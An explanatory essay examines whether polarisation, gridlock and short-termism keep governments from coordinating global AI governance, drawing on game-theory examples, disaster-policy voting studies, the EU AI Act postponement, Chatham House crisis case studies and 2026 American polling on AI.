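# Whether governments can be relied on to coordinate global AI governance despite political dysfunction

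## The argument and the terms it uses

Global AI governance is the set of rules, standards and institutions through which countries try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is voluntary. Researchers, officials and heads of AI companies have proposed agreements that would go further and limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nearly all of these proposals depend on national governments making and keeping a deal with one another. Critics reply that polarised parties, blocked legislatures and politicians focused on the next election make governments unreliable partners. Defenders point out that divided and hostile governments have reached agreements before, and argue that careful design can make up for political dysfunction.

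### What coordination could mean

Some forms of coordination require very little from a government. The least demanding is sharing information about incidents in which an AI system fails dangerously or someone uses one to do harm. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, recommend diplomatic back-channels like the "red phones" of the Cold War. An official with a counterpart abroad and permission to call can share much of this information without a vote in any legislature.

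Common testing standards require more of governments. They would have to agree on how to measure whether a model can, say, help someone break into computer networks or make a pathogen, so that a test result from one country means the same thing in another. Testing also needs funding for staff and computers, and companies have to give testers access. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviewed past security agreements for lessons about AI. At that time, international coordination had reached about this stage, with definitions of the risks and some voluntary standards.

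The most demanding form of coordination is a mutual limit on frontier AI with verification, meaning that parties can check whether others are keeping the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and curbing the riskiest kinds of AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes caps on new training runs that could either slow progress or stop it, depending on how strict they are. Checking such a cap may be feasible because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI*, frontier training may continue to need large computing clusters that are relatively easy to monitor, though more efficient algorithms could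 make monitoring harder. A government that joins has to restrain its own companies and allow some form of inspection at sites it would rather keep secret, possibly for many years.

The choice of partners also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, sets out a three-step plan. First, companies give outside evaluators employee-like access. Then companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that risks on the scale Amodei describes extend beyond a democratic coalition.

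### Why one country's rules may not be enough

A country can require safety tests only of AI models that companies build or sell on its territory, but some harms from models elsewhere would cross its borders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that losing control of AI far more intelligent than people could endanger human survival, whichever country built it. Even a sceptic such as the policy writer Anton Leicht partly agrees, doubting in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that purely national rules can deal with large cross-border spillovers, destabilising races or the misuse of open-source models.

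Competition also discourages countries from regulating alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have backed away from more ambitious rules for large-scale AI for fear of falling behind each other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the same fear leads governments to deregulate at home and make only cautious, weak commitments abroad.

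On the other side, Leicht notes that the United States, where developers build most frontier models, could handle most issues through its own state and federal institutions if it had the political momentum. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise favours putting American effort into domestic governance. Both points hold for harms that a country's own companies cause, but they hold less well for harms that begin elsewhere and offer little to a government that does not regulate because its rival does not.

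### The pessimistic argument

The case against relying on governments has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Coordination needs governments that can commit, which means making promises that others have reason to believe.
2. Commitment needs domestic support that lasts beyond one vote or one term of office.
3. Polarisation, gridlock and short-termism remove that support.
4. Governments therefore cannot be relied on to coordinate global AI governance.

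"Relied on" needs a testable definition. A government is reliable for a particular form of coordination if it is likely to act, to act in time, and to keep to what it agreed. It may meet some of these conditions but not others. A government may sign an agreement quickly, only for its successor to abandon it. A legislature may approve a sound agreement after the danger has already arrived. Amodei worries about this delay in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to act. The same government may also be reliable for coordinating on an incident hotline but not on a cap on training.

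Political dysfunction is the inability of a political system to adopt or sustain policies that most of its decision-makers prefer to the status quo. The term covers three problems that work differently.

Polarisation means that parties move apart in their policy positions, or that their supporters grow more hostile to each other. Either can happen without the other. Two parties may hold similar views on AI, for example, while one party's voters reject anything the other's leader has signed. Polarisation mainly threatens how long agreements last, since a new government has more reason to undo its predecessor's work when the parties are far apart or when undoing it pleases its supporters. It can also make it harder to agree on the risks in the first place, because, as Wilkinson and colleagues observe, people increasingly treat scientific expertise as partisan.

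Gridlock is a legislature's failure to act because those who can block a change do not agree on one. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must consent to a change. Suppose the law requires no testing of AI models, one chamber will accept only strict tests, and the other will accept only light ones. Both want to replace the current law, but it stays in force because they can't agree on a replacement. This can happen even when the chambers are on good terms. Gridlock can also help an agreement last, because veto players who can block a new law can also block its repeal if it passes.

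Short-termism means giving little weight to consequences that fall after the next election or the end of a leader's tenure. It can occur without hostile parties or a blocked legislature. A leader with a secure majority may still refuse a limit on AI that would slow growth now but prevent a disaster ten years later. Short-termism fits the definition of dysfunction a little loosely, since such a leader may sincerely prefer the status quo.

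Political dysfunction is different from a government not wanting an agreement at all. Wilkinson and colleagues call binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible", but much of their evidence concerns what the two leading powers want. They write that the United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A legislature that worked well would not change these preferences and would only carry them out more efficiently.

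### Kinds of international agreement

How much support a government needs at home depends on the kind of agreement it chooses. In international law, a treaty is any legally binding agreement between states. In US domestic law, the word covers only agreements that two-thirds of the senators present have approved, or 67 senators if all 100 attend. Ratification is the step by which a state formally binds itself to a treaty it has signed, usually after domestic approval.

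| Instrument | Legally binding? | Approval needed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty, in the US domestic sense | Yes | Two-thirds of the senators present |
| Executive agreement with congressional authority | Yes | Authority from both houses of Congress |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | Yes | No vote in Congress |
| Non-binding agreement, such as a joint statement, declaration or memorandum | No | No vote in Congress |

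Each step down the table makes an agreement easier to conclude, because more of the deals a president might strike abroad would also get the approval they need at home (political scientists call the set of such deals the win-set). Each step may also make the agreement easier for a successor to drop. The risk reports that companies make under the Hiroshima Process of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, belong at the bottom because they are voluntary. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* attributes their voluntary status to each country's wish to protect its own competitiveness, an explanation in which gridlock plays at most a small part.

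### Chesterman's three causes

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman states the pessimistic view in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a 2023 essay in Just Security. He names three causes. First, power has moved from public to private hands. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Second, most states are wary of regulating too aggressively in case innovation goes elsewhere. Third, global processes for managing collective action problems are dysfunctional, with climate change as the prime example. The tragedy he describes is that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

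Only one of these causes is dysfunction, and it occurs in global processes. Domestic politics can contribute to it but does not fully explain it. Corporate power would remain even if every parliament worked well. To show its scale, Wilkinson and colleagues cite industry estimates of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies for 2026, compared with the £100 million over two years that the British government committed in 2023 to its institute for testing AI. States are wary because they weigh the costs, which Chesterman calls rational for smaller jurisdictions. He proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but concedes that diplomats negotiated the original while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt. AI had produced no comparable shock when he wrote.

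### How two well-run governments can fail

In this example, two countries have cooperative legislatures, patient leaders and no change of government in sight. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain its frontier AI or to race. Each cell below lists country A's payoff first and country B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
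| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here without any political dysfunction.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, build a fuller model. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Although the model has no parties or elections, the countries can still get stuck in an outcome where neither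 gains by changing course alone and both would gain by changing together.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes these payoffs. It treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that make winning attractive also make the race likely to bring war or loss of control. We can represent this in the example by cutting the reward for racing alone from 5 to 2. Restraint is then the best response to restraint (3 against 2), while racing remains the best response to racing (1 against 0). If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore show restraint if *p* is above one half, whereas under the original payoffs it should race whatever the value of *p*.

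Dysfunction matters more in a trust dilemma than in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where A races even against a perfectly dependable B. In a trust dilemma, doubts about whether B's legislature will fund inspections, or whether B's next leader will honour the deal, lower *p* and may lead A to race. Repeated dealings can make restraint worthwhile even with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, since a country that cheats now may lose cooperation later.

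### Replies to the premises

Defenders answer the first premise by arguing that verification can replace much of the trust an agreement would otherwise need. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact would rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, see verification as a way for countries to commit with more confidence that others are complying, though they add that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. This reply is strong where the problem is suspicion of a rival, but it does less to address a legislature that will not authorise inspections. Leicht argues that progress so far has made verification more technically feasible but not politically acceptable.

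The second premise assumes that support has to come from a lasting political consensus, but it might come from self-interest instead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. If so, a new government would have the same reason to stay in the moratorium as the government that signed it. *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), by the same authors, treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

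The third premise is stated too broadly. Competition between political parties cannot explain China's reluctance, since China has no competitive national elections. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the difficulty is the terms, because China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Domestic obstruction also varies over time. Wilkinson and colleagues expect that a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a problem, could weaken vetoes for a while. However, an agreement that needs a catastrophe first may not meet the requirement to act in time.

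Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to forms of coordination that need lasting domestic support. Officials may still be able to share information about incidents under conditions that would cause a treaty to fail. Some writers would rely less on governments, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that private bodies work across borders more readily than states do. But *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds governance below the level of the state insufficient when the rewards for harmful conduct outweigh the disapproval it attracts, and a race for frontier AI offers very large rewards.

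## Short time horizons, and whether a crisis changes them

### Why a government may put off a precaution

Limiting frontier AI has immediate economic costs. Companies lose revenue, growth may slow, and the government has to pay inspectors. The benefit is avoiding a disaster, perhaps several years later. By then the leader who imposed the limit may have left office, so any credit goes to a successor. There may be little credit anyway, because voters cannot see a disaster that never took place. A leader who wants to win the next election therefore has a reason to spend the money on something voters will notice sooner.

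Short time horizons can block even a very good precaution. Suppose a precaution costs 10 now and prevents a loss of 30. The government gives each further year 0.7 times the weight of the year before, and acts if the weighted loss exceeds the cost.

| Years until the loss | What a loss of 30 counts as today | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | Act |
| 2 | 14.7 | Act |
| 3 | 10.3 | Act, but only just |
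| 4 | 7.2 | Wait |

The precaution prevents a loss three times its cost in every row, but the government turns it down when the loss is four or more years away. The 0.7 could represent a leader's chance of staying in office each further year, if the leader cares only about losses that happen before leaving. If that chance were 90 percent, a loss four years away would count as 19.7, and the leader would take the precaution against losses up to ten years away.

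Waiting does little harm if the precaution works at short notice. A government that waits when the loss is four years away will act a year later, when the loss counts as 10.3. Waiting does more harm when the precaution takes a long time to prepare. If a system for verifying a cap on AI training takes four years to build, this government will start a year too late.

The pessimistic argument weakens if AI is likely to cause serious harm within a term of office. In the example, a president with three years left expects a disaster in two years and acts, because the president will have to deal with it personally. Short-termism may therefore be a weaker objection to an AI agreement than to a climate agreement, whose benefits take decades to arrive. But this depends on when leaders themselves expect the harm and how likely they think it is. If the president thinks the disaster has only an even chance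 of happening, it counts as about 7.4 and the president waits. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues described AI as still a peripheral concern to decision-makers, but expected it to get more attention within two years.

### What voters reward

Leaders might look further ahead if voters rewarded them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters do. They combined county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each election. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They removed national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county that always favours one party does not distort the result.

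When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over the longer run. The $15 is an average for projects the government carried out, so additional projects would probably save less. Even so, spending on preparedness was low relative to its value. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

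Several tests in Healy and Malhotra's "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" count against simple impatience, despite the word "myopic" in the title. Voters responded to relief over the whole three years about as much as to relief in the final year. They did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, or projects that were especially large. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared goods such as clearing debris. That is a problem for an AI agreement, which would protect everyone a little and pay nobody directly. It also qualifies the hopeful point about timing, since a leader may get no credit for preventing even a disaster that is close.

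Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not care about prevention. They point out that election results show what voters rewarded, not necessarily what they wanted. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent would do the opposite. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents then judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending.

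People can make themselves look better in surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums dealing only with disaster preparedness that state legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of legislature-referred referendums in general. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster, but the result makes it less likely that voters are indifferent to preparedness.

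The two studies can both be right. People judging the imaginary governors were told what each had spent, and a referendum puts the spending on the ballot paper, but in an ordinary election few voters know what a president spent on flood control. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and add that politicians misjudge their voters. They cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Results from a small federal programme called Project Impact also hint that voters reward prevention they know about. In the late 1990s it gave grants of $500,000 or $1 million to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 percent better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, though they could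 not rule out other causes.

If lack of information is the main problem, a government that wants to limit AI can address it by making the precaution visible. Polls showing public worry about AI would not be enough, because voters also have to know which politicians acted on that worry. Floods have another advantage over AI as a political issue because voters have seen them before.

### Leaders who do not face elections

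If elections cause short-termism, governments without them should plan further ahead, but only when their leaders feel secure. A ruler who fears a coup next year may discount the future more heavily than a president with three years left. A secure ruler has more time but faces less pressure to use it well. Besley and Burgess (2002), cited by Healy and Malhotra, found that politicians in India responded more actively to crises where the media had a greater presence. If that holds more widely, a government that controls its press may neglect risks that an elected one would have to address.

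Past disasters do not clearly favour governments with elections or those without. The worst nuclear accident in history, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened in a one-party state. Elected governments responded to COVID-19 in very different ways. Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures, while New Zealand, like China, tried to eliminate the virus. These cases are few, and countries with and without elections also differ in wealth, administrative skill and press freedom, so the cases cannot isolate the effect of elections. But they make it risky to assume that China would be a more far-sighted partner in an AI agreement because its leaders do not campaign for votes.

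### Europe's postponed rules

Officials who are not directly answerable to voters can also delay precautions. The European Commission, whose members do not stand for election, proposed in November 2025 to delay part of the EU's AI Act. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from June 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The law firm Steptoe notes that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

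Lawmakers gave their reasons in the opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change. They said complying had become a heavier burden than expected because of delays in producing technical standards for compliance and in setting up the national bodies that would supervise companies and check their products. The European Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, but Parliament and the Council of the EU chose fixed dates. The Council also presented the law as a step towards making Europe more competitive.

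Civil society groups objected that the delay leaves people unprotected. *AI Omnibus*, from the European civil liberties organisation ECNL, warns that providers of systems that break the rules will probably rush them to market in the meantime. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* adds that the law weakens transparency and creates new loopholes. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which many other groups signed, asked the EU to reject the change because of both its substance and the procedure used. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that reopening the Act also undermines the work of companies that had prepared for it.

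Other critics thought the change did not go far enough. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had overregulated high-risk AI and bought itself time instead of fixing the problem. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry is similarly impatient with the EU's wider deregulation drive.

Short-termism explains part of this. The duties would have imposed costs on companies in 2026 in return for protection spread over later years. The same law also banned AI systems that make fake sexual images of real people, with effect from December 2026. Lawmakers moved quickly against that harm, which was already visible and had identifiable victims. The official reasons for postponing the duties were still partly valid, since a company can hardly follow an unfinished standard. But governments had neglected some of the preparation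 themselves, which then gave them a good reason to postpone. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and that several member states had not yet named an enforcement body.

Gridlock had little to do with it, because the EU passed the amendment within about eight months. Competition probably mattered more. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute Europe's wider move from safety towards competitiveness to industry pressure, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash. They also report that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels grew by more than half in the four years to 2025. The case has limited bearing on frontier AI, since the EU left its duties for general-purpose AI models in force, as Steptoe points out. But it does show that a precaution passed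 into law may still not be carried out, even when the legislature works.

### The case for expecting a crisis to help

Some people who doubt that governments will act on AI in advance expect them to act after a focusing event, because a harm that has already happened is hard to discount. Wilkinson and colleagues build their Chatham House paper around this idea, but stress that they are not saying a crisis would be desirable.

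They begin with the barriers to acting now, including the rivalry between the United States and China. Middle powers and developing countries fear losing access to frontier technology, so they are less keen on strict rules. International institutions cannot enforce much, and the UN's need for consensus tends to weaken agreements to the least that everyone will accept. Regulators know far less than the companies they regulate and mostly rely on what developers report about themselves or choose to share. Falling trust in the media and governments makes it harder to agree on the risks.

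Few of these barriers are political dysfunction, so a crisis would have to change what governments want, as well as what their legislatures will let them do. The Chatham House paper gives reasons to think it could do both. A sudden disaster makes hidden harms obvious, so leaders reconsider whether inaction is really the better choice. Emergency powers also temporarily concentrate authority in ministers, regulators or technical experts, which can ease gridlock because fewer people are able to block a decision.

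The opportunity a crisis creates does not last, because people lose interest, opponents regroup, or another crisis takes over. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, polls cited by Healy and Malhotra found that 30 percent of residents in late 2006 put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real drop may have been smaller, but the city's history also suggests that urgency fades. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government set out to improve the levees by 1978. It moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

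### What separated good responses from bad ones

According to the Chatham House paper, the Chernobyl disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. The disaster drew attention to a danger that crossed borders, and governments could already negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper then studies three later crises in more detail.

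| Crisis | Who suffered | Was the cause clear? | Were institutions ready? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | All major economies at once | Yes, experts understood how the panic spread | Yes, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | New banking rules in many countries and a new international board |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Victims worldwide, more or less at random | Yes, a known software flaw | In Britain, yes; internationally, no | Reforms in Britain, few international rules |
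| COVID-19, from 2019 | Every country, but governments blamed one another | No, its origin was disputed | Weakly, since the World Health Organization could not enforce anything | Separate national responses and little lasting international structure |

The financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to supply money and rescue banks. Governments then turned an older forum into the Financial Stability Board to strengthen oversight and standards, the Basel III framework raised the capital that banks must hold, and the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Some of the new rules work automatically. Regulators score the largest banks, and those that score above a threshold face closer supervision and must hold extra capital. Such rules are useful where politics is unreliable, because nobody has to win a new vote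 each time a risk grows. Chatham House notes that people still dispute how well the response worked, and that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

In one day in May 2017, WannaCry, a ransomware program that locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and stopped spreading when an independent researcher bought a web domain. Companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre handled much of the response through informal contacts, and Britain then centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Almost no international rules followed, because no international body had the authority or a procedure ready. The paper concludes that a narrow, technical crisis may be easier to coordinate on than a very broad one, since experts can deal with it before heads of government have to.

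COVID-19 is the strongest evidence against expecting a large enough disaster to produce cooperation. Officials recorded more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet governments competed for vaccines, argued over who was to blame and mostly acted on their own. Even the later pandemic agreement left important commitments non-binding.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a good response depends on four conditions: the harm falls on all the major powers, people agree on what happened, capable institutions already exist, and somebody has accepted authority to act. The financial crisis met all four, but COVID-19 did not.

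An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19. If an AI system helped someone attack a power grid, the country that suffered might blame a rival government, and the company that built the system would hold most of the evidence. Experts might not be able to explain why the system behaved as it did. The obstacles the paper lists at the start, especially weak institutions and disagreement over facts, are much the same as those that spoiled the pandemic response. A crisis would not remove them. It might make governments more willing to overcome them, but the pandemic shows that governments can be slow to respond or can focus on protecting their own countries.

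### Preparing an agreement in advance

The paper's answer is to prepare before the crisis arrives, mainly through "off-the-shelf" agreements that diplomats draft in advance and governments adopt when the politics change. The model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States had led work on a draft years before enough governments were ready to accept it, and the existing text sped up the final agreement.

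For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues say such a draft needs a fixed core that sets out its scope, main obligations and means of implementation. It should come in modules, so that governments can use the parts that fit the crisis they face, and rely where possible on existing enforcement bodies. States would agree in advance on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and on the procedures that crossing one would set off. Some of this needs no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes.

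At home, the paper recommends that governments give their AI safety and security institutes a formal role in emergencies, more money, and powers that take effect under predefined conditions. It also recommends technical tools, such as procedures for shutting down a model, and better channels for companies to share what they know.

Drafting costs little enough that even a short-sighted government may do it, though such a government may also neglect it because the cost comes now and the benefit later. In the example at the start, suppose a draft costs 1 and raises the chance of avoiding the loss of 30 by 20 percentage points, which is worth 6 on average. If the loss is four years away, the government values that benefit at 1.4 today, so it pays for the draft even though it refused to pay 10 for the full precaution.

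Wilkinson and colleagues want states to draft agreements before a crisis, agreeing on the key obligations but leaving the hardest questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until later. For a cap on training, those questions include who may inspect a data centre and what China would let outsiders see. A draft that leaves out inspection would save diplomats some time after a crisis, but they would still have to settle the most difficult part under pressure. Agreements drafted in advance therefore look more promising for sharing information and handling emergencies than for a mutual limit on frontier AI.

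### Do famous crises give a fair picture?

Any lesson from past crises depends on which ones we look at. The Chatham House paper covers three, chosen for their different levels of global impact and different kinds of response. It includes a clear failure and mentions climate change as another. Still, all three were already recognised as major crises, so the paper leaves out disasters that received little attention and near misses that officials forgot. To find out how much crises help, we would need to know how often agreements follow crises of every kind, and how often they come about without one. The paper describes the Kigali Amendment as having waited for political alignment, and mentions no sudden disaster that prompted it.

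Healy and Malhotra come closer to an unselected sample, though only for spending within the United States. Across more than 15,000 combinations of county and election, greater disaster damage brought more relief spending but no significant increase in preparedness spending, even though federal policy in some of those years directed certain preparedness funds to recently damaged areas. They infer that only exceptional disasters such as Katrina change priorities. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a series of moderate accidents might lead to compensation and apologies without much prevention.

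A crisis can also pull attention towards the wrong danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US federal government spent heavily on preventing terrorism. Its spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra think the new focus on terrorism explains the drop, which came before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. A first AI crisis involving financial fraud might similarly produce strict rules on fraud and leave governments with less time and money for the risk of losing control of a more capable system.

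### If the first crisis is too large

In every case in the paper, governments recovered and could study what had gone wrong and write new rules. Recovery might not be possible after a loss of control over superintelligent AI. A smaller disaster might be severe enough to make leaders willing to cooperate, but it could also disable the banks, networks or public agencies that a coordinated response would need.

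Whether this is a serious objection depends on the order in which harms arrive. Weaker AI systems come before stronger ones, so smaller accidents may well come first and serve as warnings, as WannaCry did. It was costly but survivable. However, people have to recognise a warning. The Chatham House paper itself emphasises whether people see an event as an isolated failure or as a sign of a wider threat. If a company fixes a fault and moves on, everyone may see it as an isolated failure. Capabilities could also improve so fast that there is little time between a small accident and a much larger one.

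Suppose governments wait for a serious AI crisis before they act. Let *q* be the chance that people cannot recover from the first such crisis, and *g* the chance that a recoverable crisis leads to adequate rules in time. Waiting then succeeds with probability (1 − *q*) × *g*. If *q* is 10 percent and *g* is 50 percent, that is 45 percent. Draft treaties, hotlines and well-funded institutes can raise *g*, but even perfect preparation would raise the chance of success only to 90 percent. To reduce the remaining 10 percent risk, governments would need tests, monitoring or limits in force before the first crisis, when the burden is immediate and the danger is still easy to discount.

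## Party divisions over AI

If governments limit frontier AI before any crisis, the limits will have to survive elections, which is more likely if both main parties support them. Climate policy is the usual example of what happens without such support. Democrats and Republicans disagree about how serious climate change is and what to do about it, and US membership in the Paris Agreement has depended on which party holds the presidency. AI does not yet divide Americans this deeply. Large numbers in both parties are worried about it and want more regulation. However, liberals have become more worried since 2023 while conservatives have not, and the parties disagree about how much it matters to lead the world in AI.

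### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for because they can be badly biased. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively, though the question's wording affected the results. In June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle option. When Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good.

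Poll questions about extreme risks also need careful reading, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. A much smaller share, 27 percent, thought AI was likely to cause human extinction in a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

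Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 86 percent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support that broad has to include most Republicans. If Republicans made up 30 percent of the sample and accounted for all of the 14 percent who did not support the standards, the other 16 percent, just over half of Republicans, would still support them.

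*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives results by party from a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Overall, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. The polling company YouGov asked similar questions of people who had signed up to its panel, covering the pace of AI in May and June (YouGov, 2026) and how serious they thought the risks were in September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) adds a question about national leadership from its June survey.

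| View | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Roser, from Pew, June | 56% | 49% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September | 76% | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% |
| It is extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | Pew Research Center, June | 34% | 54% |

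Republicans are divided among themselves on most of these questions, so many would agree with a Republican politician who wanted to slow AI down. They differ most from Democrats in how strongly they feel about the risks and how much they value American leadership. Even on leadership, age matters more than party. Pew found that 56 percent of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership was highly important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

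The AP-NORC poll also asked what the government should prioritise. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competition with countries such as China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. An agreement presented as a way to keep people in control of AI would therefore start with broader support than one presented as environmental policy.

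### Why the gap may be growing

Most of the recent change in concern about AI has been among liberals and Democrats. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were worried rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. Pew's surveys show a smaller change in the same direction. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, the Republican figure was almost the same and the Democratic figure had risen by five points.

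The party gap was 5 points on the table's spring question about speed and 22 points on the September one. Different pollsters asked the questions in different words and recruited people in different ways, which probably explains some of the difference, so these results may not mean that the parties split much faster.

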